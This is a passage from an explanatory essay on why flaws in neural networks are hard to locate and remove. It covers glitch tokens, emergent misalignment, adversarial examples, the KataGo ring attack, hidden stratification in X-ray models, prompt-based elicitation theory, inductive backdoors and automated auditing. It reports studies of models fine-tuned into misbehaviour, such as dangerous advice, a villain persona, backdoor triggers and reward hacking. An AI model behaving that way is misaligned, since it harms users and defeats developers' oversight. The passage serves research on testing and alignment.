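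Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress invented features through a narrow layer and then recover them, using the formula *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). Here *x* lists the features, *W* holds their directions, which are learned rather than chosen by hand, *b* is a set of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With five features and two neurons, the trained network kept only the two most important features if all five were usually present. If each feature was rare, the network stored more of them, although they interfered with one another. Rare features seldom occur together, so training favours this arrangement, and a tester who samples ordinary inputs will seldom see the interference.

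These were tiny networks with synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real ones. Neurons in real language models do seem to have mixed meanings. According to a LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 may have missed good explanations for some of the others, and superposition is only one possible reason for mixed meanings. Even so, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) at Anthropic, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the unwanted connections that superposition creates a central issue in explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than on one example.

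### Tokens that training missed

Some flaws can be located exactly. Each token in a language model's vocabulary has its own row of numbers, called an *embedding*, which the network looks up as its first step. Developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the network on another. A string that is common in the first collection, such as somebody's username, may be almost absent from the second. Training then barely changes that token's row, and the network may produce garbled or invented text when the token appears in a prompt. People call these *glitch tokens*, and the most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

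Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out how to list them automatically. Many models keep one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for writing them. In the reading table, the row of a token that never appears in training stays at its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so short rows are suspicious. Other models use the same table for both jobs. At every training step, the network lowers the score of all the tokens that were not the right next one, and tokens that are never right drift in a common direction. Land and Bartolo therefore averaged the rows of some tokens known to be unused, to get a reference row *u*, and measured how far each row *E*ᵢ points away from it:

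*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*E*ᵢ · *u*) ÷ (‖*E*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

A value near zero suggests the token is untrained. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. If the model gave a token a probability below 1% on every prompt, they counted the token as confirmed.

The method confirmed 10 tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B. Land and Bartolo also tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of one open model, OLMo, to see what the 2% shortcut missed. 191 tokens failed, and the shortcut had caught 175 of them.

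These flaws come close to passing all four tests of a discrete defect. Inspectors can count them and point to the row for each one. A developer can strip the offending string from users' input without changing any other answer. A model that can't repeat an ordinary string on request is plainly not doing what its makers intended. The count depends on the 1% cut-off, since the measure rises smoothly with how often a token appeared in training, but the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because most of the models with such tokens show a separate cluster near zero. The list also leaves out tokens that stand for fragments of a character, because the method can't produce test prompts for them.

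The method works because its inventors knew the mechanism in advance and the vocabulary gave them a complete list of places to check, which is not available for most flaws. Even with that list, they had to check each model separately. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B each have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 glitch tokens in the smaller model and 800 in the larger one.

### Ten directions out of 2.1 million

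In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming tasks whose sample answers contained insecure code and no warning about it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent misalignment* is now the usual name for broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training.

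Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not respond this way.

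To find out what had changed inside the model, the team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They compared how active each direction was on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 that looked most promising. Then they *steered* the original GPT-4o by adding one direction at a time to its activations while it wrote, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Ten directions stood out because adding them made the original model misbehave and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

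The strongest of the ten is most active on speech by morally dubious characters in the text that language models learn from. The team named it the "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comic villain. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model in that comparison from every aligned one. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

Narrowing 2.1 million features to ten is impressive, but the number depends on the filter as much as on the model, and the ten don't all do the same thing. The toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, whereas a direction for satire did produce errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated this kind of search in several models and selected about 30 candidates per model for steering. Of the 200 features that rose most and the 200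 that fell most, the majority had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned matters such as prompt structure. Among the rest, features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play had risen, while features for refusal, empathy and crisis response had fallen.

Harmful training doesn't seem to have created these features. Wang and colleagues also got broad misbehaviour from reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. They argue that so little information was unlikely to create a villainous persona from nothing, and that training probably used something the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this more directly by extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists and then intervening on them, with random directions for comparison. Zhang, Weckauff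 and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

The flaw is partly a matter of degree. A model presumably needs something like the toxic persona feature to recognise a villain's speech or write a villain into a story, so removing the feature altogether might well make the model worse at other tasks. The problem was that the feature became active in answers to people who wanted help with their money.

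### Compact in the activations, spread over the weights

A flaw that appears along one direction can also involve much of the network. A direction in a layer of 4,000 neurons consists of 4,000 numbers. If the previous layer also has 4,000 neurons, 16 million weights connect the two, and all the earlier layers also affect how active the direction becomes. Further training may change many of these weights slightly, with a combined effect along one direction. Engineers can then use that direction to detect the misbehaviour, and even suppress it, without knowing which weights to correct. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the software has to apply it to every answer.

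The change in the weights can also be compact if engineers force it to be. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and others, who produced emergent misalignment by training a very small add-on to a single table of weights. For the 16 million weights above, such an add-on would have only 8,000 numbers, and deleting it would restore the old model exactly. This works only if the change has been kept separate from the start, whereas the long training of a commercial model alters most of its weights together.

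Even a correct location may be a poor guide to repair. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed this for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). To find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, researchers scramble the activations for the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model loses the answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, that layer seems to hold the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that this tracing was almost no help in choosing which layer's weights to edit, and that edits could succeed in layers where it had found little trace of the fact.

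Tracing shows where information passes on its way to the answer, but an editor needs to know where a change will alter that answer without disrupting others. These places need not be the same. The models tested were small by today's standards and the flaws were single facts, so the result may not hold for every kind of behaviour. It does show that claims about where a flaw is and how to remove it need separate evidence.

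*BLOCK-EM* (2026) proposes using a fixed dictionary of features during further training to block the ones behind emergent misalignment. Engineers would not have to find the responsible weights afterwards, but they would need to know beforehand which features to block.

### What retraining leaves behind

The simplest repair is more training, which at first seemed to work well. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5%.

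The repair seemed incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on another subject had apparently suppressed the broad misbehaviour without removing the narrow tendency behind it. Wang and colleagues warned that light retraining might not cure other kinds of misalignment. They noted that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew what the bad behaviour was and could produce it at will.

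Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, then tested such repairs with different questions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and afterwards on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could look well behaved on the standard questions, but they misbehaved again when the prompt contained cues that resembled the insecure code, such as a request to format the answer as Python code.

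They saw the same thing when they mixed good and bad examples from the start:

| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A larger share of insecure code in the training data raised the rate of bad answers on average, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check that this wasn't chance. A developer who removed half the bad examples from a dataset could therefore make the model worse on some questions.

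This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier success. The later training used ordinary conversation, whereas the best repair at OpenAI used secure code, which may have reached programming contexts that conversation missed. The remedies also lowered the rate of bad answers even when the cues were present. But engineers can't conclude from a score of 0.1% on 44 questions that they have removed a flaw, because they may only have narrowed the conditions under which it appears.

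### Patterns that are useful and fragile

Emergent misalignment at least begins with bad data. Other flaws seem to come from the same things that make a network good at its job. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. One recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a tiny step in whichever direction raises the loss:

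*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

Here *x* is the original picture, *x*′ the altered one, and ε the size of the step.

A simple classifier shows why a flaw can be hard to locate. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a dog if the total is above zero. A photograph of a dog scores 1.5. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, too little for anyone to notice, always in the direction that lowers the total. The score drops by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a dog. Deleting any one weight would change the score by at most 0.01. Every weight contributes to the mistake, and the same weights produce the correct answer for the original photograph.

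Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are vulnerable to small changes in a picture because they rely on patterns that predict the right label but that such changes can reverse. They altered training pictures slightly so that a network mistook each one for another class, then relabelled the pictures to match the mistakes. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with dogs labelled as cats. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on unaltered photographs. The faint patterns that fooled the first network must therefore have carried real information about cats and dogs.

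If adversarial examples can exploit fragile patterns that also help a network classify images correctly, at least some of them aren't caused by a malfunction, and an engineer who stops the network from using those patterns also removes some useful information. Ilyas and colleagues studied image classifiers of their time, and their result doesn't show that every adversarial example arises this way.

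Engineers can still add correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data and retrain the network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested how far such a repair extends. They generated pictures that image classifiers got wrong in two ways. Gradient-based methods, such as the one above, use the slope of the loss to find the most harmful change. DeepHunter, a coverage-driven tool, alters pictures at random, such as by rotating or brightening them, and prioritizes those that activate neurons earlier tests did not.

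Retraining networks on the gradient-based failures lowered their accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures (*p* = 0.024), and retraining on DeepHunter's failures did not repair the gradient-based ones. The result was the same when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast and pixel values, so it did not depend on rotation and blurring, which the gradient-based methods can't produce. Retraining of either kind also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures (*p* = 0.002), so the repairs affected the networks' other behaviour too.

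These *p*-values show that the differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure the size of the differences. The networks were also small. Still, the pattern implies that two teams with different testing tools would compile different lists of defects from the same network, and that fixing the defects on one list would not shorten the other.

### The ring in Go

The board game Go ought to be an easier case. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give several reasons in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a defender need not give up ordinary strength to resist attack. The rules also determine who has won, so everyone can agree that a blunder that loses the game is a mistake.

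In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, then a search explores possible continuations. How well it plays depends largely on the amount of search per move, measured in *visits*. The researchers trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

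The researchers' first attack on the Go program KataGo exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker then passed too, and won 99.9% of the games. The researchers responded by adding a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before. This looks like the removal of a discrete defect, but the rule only stopped the misjudgement from affecting games and left the weights behind it unchanged.

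An attacker trained against the repaired program found a quite different way to win. It let KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player. It also won 72% of games against the original KataGo at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

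One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. Other people have used ring attacks to beat several other leading Go programs.

Wang and colleagues had some success in locating the weakness. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one with the ring broken. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (groups of neurons that apply the same weights across the board) differed sharply. Later training against ring attacks changed the same channels. These results narrowed down where to look for the flaw, but nobody used them to repair it.

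In December 2022, KataGo's developers began retraining the program against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which one was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games at 32 visits. The researchers then trained their attacker further against the new KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

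Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. One was the developers' own, after another year of practice on such positions. For another, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. They also built a new Go program on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design that KataGo uses was the cause. In each case they trained new attackers:

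| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
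| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack doesn't involve rings, and the researchers found it only because they started from an early version of their attacker that had not yet settled on using rings.

The defences gave some protection. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and most of the new win rates were well below the original 97% against an undefended KataGo. But the attacks still took far less computing to train than the programs they defeated. The gift attack needed 6% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the separately trained ring attacker needed less than 5% of its opponent's. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause. Tseng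 and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against its equal may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

The number of flaws in KataGo depends on how they are counted. Human players see the rings as variations on one trick, and an expert can quickly teach a beginner to watch for it. KataGo did not generalise in that way, and after learning to handle rings of one size or filling, it was still vulnerable to others. If all the rings count as one flaw, nobody has removed it, but if each variant counts separately, the developers have removed several and no one can tell how many are left.

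Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program safe, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

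## What sets off a flaw that ordinary use does not show?

KataGo's trouble with rings stayed hidden until an opponent built the right shape on the board. Many flaws similarly stay hidden because they cause failures only in rare circumstances. If engineers could list all the circumstances that might matter, they could test them in combination before release. For ordinary software, they can often write such a list, and they need to test fewer combinations than one might expect.

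### How many conditions a software bug needs

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) presents evidence on how many conditions must hold at once before a bug causes a failure. One example is a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. This bug needs two conditions, so a tester who tries every pair of settings will find it.

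Their evidence included 15 years of US medical device recalls, 109 of which had records detailed enough to count the conditions that set off the flaw. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of these flaws, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In bug reports for early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of failures needed one or two conditions and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues added 329 error reports from a large data system under development at NASA, and again none needed more than six conditions.

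In some famous accidents, one condition was enough to set off the flaw. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. The network on the warship USS Yorktown crashed after someone entered a zero in a database field.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six settings but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

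The saving is large. A program with 20 yes-or-no settings has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible configurations. To count the combinations of *n* settings at a time, one multiplies the number of ways to choose *n* of the 20 by the 2ⁿ values they can take:

| Settings at a time | Ways to choose them | Values for each choice | Combinations to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 4 | 760 |
| 6 | 38,760 | 64 | 2,480,640 |

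The last number is larger than the number of configurations, but every test fixes all 20 settings and so covers 38,760 groups of six. If no test repeated a combination, 64 tests would cover the groups of six and four would cover the pairs. Some repetition is unavoidable, so real test sets are several times larger, but they still contain far fewer than a million tests.

The rule rests on failures that somebody noticed, reported and understood. Another 233 medical recalls were too vague to use. A failure that needs twelve unusual conditions would seldom happen, and might never reach a database. To check one version of this worry, Kuhn and colleagues compared released products with products under development. They expected the released products to have more complicated bugs, since testers should already have removed the simple ones, but the data did not clearly show this. They also limited their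 claim to software whose settings take a small number of separate values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on a complicated order of events.

### Prompts have no short list of settings

A prompt can vary in far more ways than a set of 20 switches. A prompt of 100 tokens, each with 100,000 possible values, has 4,950 pairs of positions and about 50 trillion combinations of two tokens. Even a perfectly efficient tester would need ten billion prompts to try them all.

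Testers therefore describe inputs by broader attributes, which someone has to choose. In *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024), human experts decide which attributes to vary and which to hold fixed. Testers must also divide continuous quantities such as brightness into a few levels (*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2022). These choices affect what the tester can claim afterwards. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests networks that answer questions about pictures, describes a tester who alters both the picture and the question. If each complete alteration counts as one value, testing all pairs means trying every altered picture with every altered question. If the tester instead treats the type and strength of an alteration as separate settings, far fewer tests are needed, but they cover only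 the simpler combinations.

*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few attributes to interact. That is plausible for handwritten code, because programmers usually combine only a few conditions at a time. A network adds up many small contributions, so its failures can need far more conditions. The dog classifier described earlier gave a photograph a score of 1.5, and an invisible change to one pixel lowered the score by 0.0002. At that rate, an attacker would have to change 7,500 pixels together to bring the score to zero.

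In some cases, it may be feasible to find the combinations of words that affect a language model's answer. *SPEX* (2025) looks for words or sentences in a prompt that jointly influence the answer, by hiding different sets of them and recording how the output changes. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that these joint effects are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large group of words matters together, smaller groups within it usually matter too. A search can then start with small groups and build up, instead of trying all 2ⁿ ways of hiding *n* words. But this explains the model's answer to an existing prompt, and doesn't tell a tester which prompts to write.

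### Patients without a chest drain

A flaw that needs only one condition can also stay hidden if nobody has put that condition on the list. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes such a flaw in a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network had to detect, among other things, pneumothorax, a buildup of air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray.

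The researchers measured the network by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. They also measured how many of its positive reports were correct:

| Cases of pneumothorax | AUC | Positive reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
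| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so a network could score well by detecting the drain. The network did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because they had not yet been treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The drain may not explain the whole gap in performance, since cases with drains were also more common in the data and had more reliable labels.

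This network failed on ordinary inputs, without any attack. One radiologist found the problem by looking through the network's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. Nobody had labeled the test images by whether they showed a drain before then. In Kuhn's terms, the failure needed a single condition, and testing one setting at a time would have exposed it if "has a chest drain" had been among the settings.

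Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two other ways of finding such groups. In the first, a radiologist divided hip fractures into types and found that a network that detected 98.1% of the fractures overall caught only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. This works if the expert thinks of the right types. In the second, a program sorted chest X-rays into clusters by a network's internal activations. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in a cluster with many, so comparing the clusters would have given a person a good clue. The same method failed to separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

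*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical networks fail don't always match the information hospitals record about their patients. Some failures depend on how a machine took the image, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), and clustering a network's internal activations may miss these because training tends to make the activations less sensitive to such differences.

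### Ten sentences that each prove little

In a language model, a flaw may also need no particular condition at all, because many weak hints in the prompt can have the same effect together. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical account of how this could work. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved. The probability of a text *s* is then

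*P*(*s*) = α*P*₋(*s*) + (1 − α)*P*₊(*s*)

where *P*₋ is the badly behaved source, *P*₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the small weight of the bad source before anyone has typed a prompt. It is as if someone drew lots at the start to decide which of two authors would write the whole text. A reader who sees the first page can't be sure who the author is, but can judge whose style it resembles.

The model continues a prompt according to the same probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad source is writing, once the prompt is *s*, are

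odds after the prompt = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) ÷ *P*₊(*s*)]

The second factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more typical the prompt is of the bad source than of the good one. The ratio for a whole prompt is the product of the ratios for its sentences, each judged in the light of those before it. If the odds start at one in a million and every sentence is four times as likely from the bad source, they change as follows:

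| Sentences in the prompt | Likelihood ratio | Odds of the bad source | Probability of the bad source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 0.066 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 12 | 16,777,216 | 16.8 | 94% |

After ten sentences the probability is 51%. Removing any one of them would lower it to 21%, so an inspector could not identify a single sentence as the trigger. An attacker could supply these sentences deliberately, but a novelist who pastes in several pages of a villain's dialogue might also supply them by accident.

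Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and make two main assumptions. The bad source must have an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt. Its text must also favour it over the good source by an average log ratio of more than β per sentence. Then there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

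(1 ÷ β) × [log(1 ÷ α) + log(1 ÷ ε) + log 4]

In the worked example β is log 4, or about 1.39. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives about 15 sentences.

Because the formula contains the logarithm of α, making bad behaviour much rarer gives only a little protection. If further training made the bad source a thousand times less likely, the user would need five more sentences to bring out the bad behaviour. The user would also need about five more if the developer generated 1,000 answers and always showed the best one. Instructions from the developer at the start of the conversation and the model's own polite replies also help, because both are evidence for the good source.

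The researchers tested this on Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They couldn't extract a bad component from a model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable as a stand-in. About three sentences of the copy's text made the original model behave badly, close to the length they had estimated from their measurements. They estimated β at about 20 for these two models, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of nearly 500 million per sentence, compared with 4 in the table. Ordinary text would presumably be much weaker evidence than text from a model trained to be disagreeable.

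### Where the mixture may break down

Anyone can write a model's probabilities as a mixture of two sources, but the theorem applies only if the bad source stays bad. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, whatever came before. This model has no source that stays bad, so a prompt full of harmful sentences would not make another more likely. A tester who asked only single questions could not distinguish it from a model that had such a source. Wolf and colleagues leave open how far real models divide into the kind of components they assume.

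The evidence may also grow more slowly than the table suggests. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed a small Llama model up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath, then asked whether it would make certain statements. As the number of examples grew, the probability of matching answers stayed low at first, then rose steeply and levelled off, much as in the table. A formula that added accumulated evidence to the log of the starting odds predicted the model's answers well on held-out data (*r* = 0.98). But in this formula, the hundredth example added less evidence than the first. If the evidence grew only with the square root of the number of sentences, the ten sentences in the table would become about a hundred.

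Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model along internal directions, as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic persona. Steering moved the whole curve, as though it had changed the starting odds, so a slightly steered model may need a much shorter prompt to show the behaviour. They chose behaviours they expected to bring out within 128 examples, so their results don't show that every behaviour responds this way.

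Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran a stricter test of the idea that models learn from prompts by Bayes' rule, and concluded that they do not. A Bayesian who expects the next few observations to raise her estimate should raise it now, so she can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. For data whose order carries no information, the models' predictions violated this requirement. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink as it should with more data.

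That result only partly weakens Wolf's argument. The formula for the odds follows from the probabilities of whole texts, so it holds however the network arrives at them. But the result casts doubt on the idea of two fixed authors whose sentences a reader can weigh one by one, and without that idea there is no reason to expect the same ratio from every sentence.

Safety training can also change the ratio. If the good source includes many conversations in which a user writes something vile and the assistant declines to join in, a vile prompt is hardly evidence for the bad source. Wolf and colleagues found weak evidence of the opposite effect. Their estimate of β was one-fifth as large for a Llama model without safety training as for one with it, so the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. They offer this only as a conjecture, based on two behaviours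 in one family of models from 2023.

### Triggers that are not in the training data

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the classic case, an attacker puts both into the training data, where a careful reader could in principle find them.

Training can also produce backdoors that nobody designed. Dubiński and colleagues, who found the Python cues described earlier, also trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, the model gave no bad answers to the standard questions about unrelated subjects. It gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry. As with the chest drain, one condition was enough to set off the flaw. Few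 testers would have thought of fish, though someone who had read the recipes might have.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes backdoors whose trigger never appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the machine in the film *Terminator 2*. When they then told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of the machine in that film. The model had combined the new training with what it had already learned about the films. Because the training examples showed only benevolent goals, reading them one at a time would not have revealed the backdoor.

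*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a related result by the same researchers, in which training a model on outdated bird names made it behave more generally as if it were in the 19th century. *Behavioral Couplings* itself reports that training on documents can link two behaviours in a model, with no visible effect until later training on one of them brings out the other. The later training is then the trigger, and no earlier prompt would set off the flaw.

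Attempts to remove an unwanted behaviour can create new triggers. In *inoculation prompting*, developers take the training examples that show a bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for it. They hope the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on another dataset from Betley's group, which mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Models trained on it tend to claim to be Hitler when a question uses the same unusual format as those 90 questions.

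The added instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. It worked for seven of the ten models, which claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of their answers without an instruction and in almost all of them with the training instruction. But an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also set off the behaviour in a substantial share of answers, as did one to be funny when role-playing, and neither was in the training data. The instruction to be funny had no effect on some models and produced the false identity in up to 90% of answers from others, although the models differed only in their random seed. A list of triggers for one model would therefore be wrong for another trained with a different seed.

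With a different inoculation instruction, only very similar wording brought the behaviour back, so the outcome depends heavily on details. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes that nobody has systematically explained why some behaviours spread far beyond the context in which a model learned them and others don't. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), researchers deliberately built an extreme case. They gave a model the same questions after either of two short strings, and further training with one string reduced its performance with the other to zero. They say natural failures may not look like this.

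A tester also has to decide what counts as a trigger, since most models will act like a villain if asked to. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes comparing the trained model with the same model before training:

strength = (trained model with the prompt − trained model with a neutral prompt) − (original model with the prompt − original model with a neutral prompt)

Each term is the rate of unwanted behaviour. If a prompt raises the rate from 2% to 30% in the trained model, and from 1% to 25% in the original, the strength is 28 − 24 = 4 percentage points. Most of the effect was there before the training, so it would be misleading to call the prompt a backdoor that the training created.

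### Programs that search for triggers

Since nobody can list the triggers in advance, researchers have built language models to search for them. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trained one model, the investigator, to write prompts that bring out a described behaviour in another. The researchers measured success over 25 samples for each target behaviour. In one experiment, an investigator with only the first round of training reached a success rate of 0.755.

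More recent tools test a model through whole conversations. In Petri, an open tool for automated audits, an auditor model invents a situation and plays the user and any software involved, while the target model responds. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour being tested. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the result depends on the material given to the auditor. They ran 20 audits for each combination of auditor, target and material, and gave the auditor 60 turns in each.

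In *reward hacking*, a model uses an unintended workaround to finish an impossible programming task. The average scores for this flaw changed greatly depending on what the auditor was given, although the target models stayed the same. Giving the auditor an existing program as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a related test raised the score for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

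Slater and colleagues then gave the auditors only the abstract of the paper describing the related test, without any records, and most of the increase remained. The auditors had apparently benefited mainly from a better description of what to look for. This is encouraging for anyone who already has a good description, but much less so for someone looking for a flaw that nobody has thought of. The effect of the records also disappeared when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently, and neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours they tested.

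A lower score can mean that the auditor searched badly or that the target behaves better in that setting. In the two pairs where the existing program reduced reward hacking, it also made the invented situations more realistic, so the lower scores may better reflect how the target behaves in real work. The average scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

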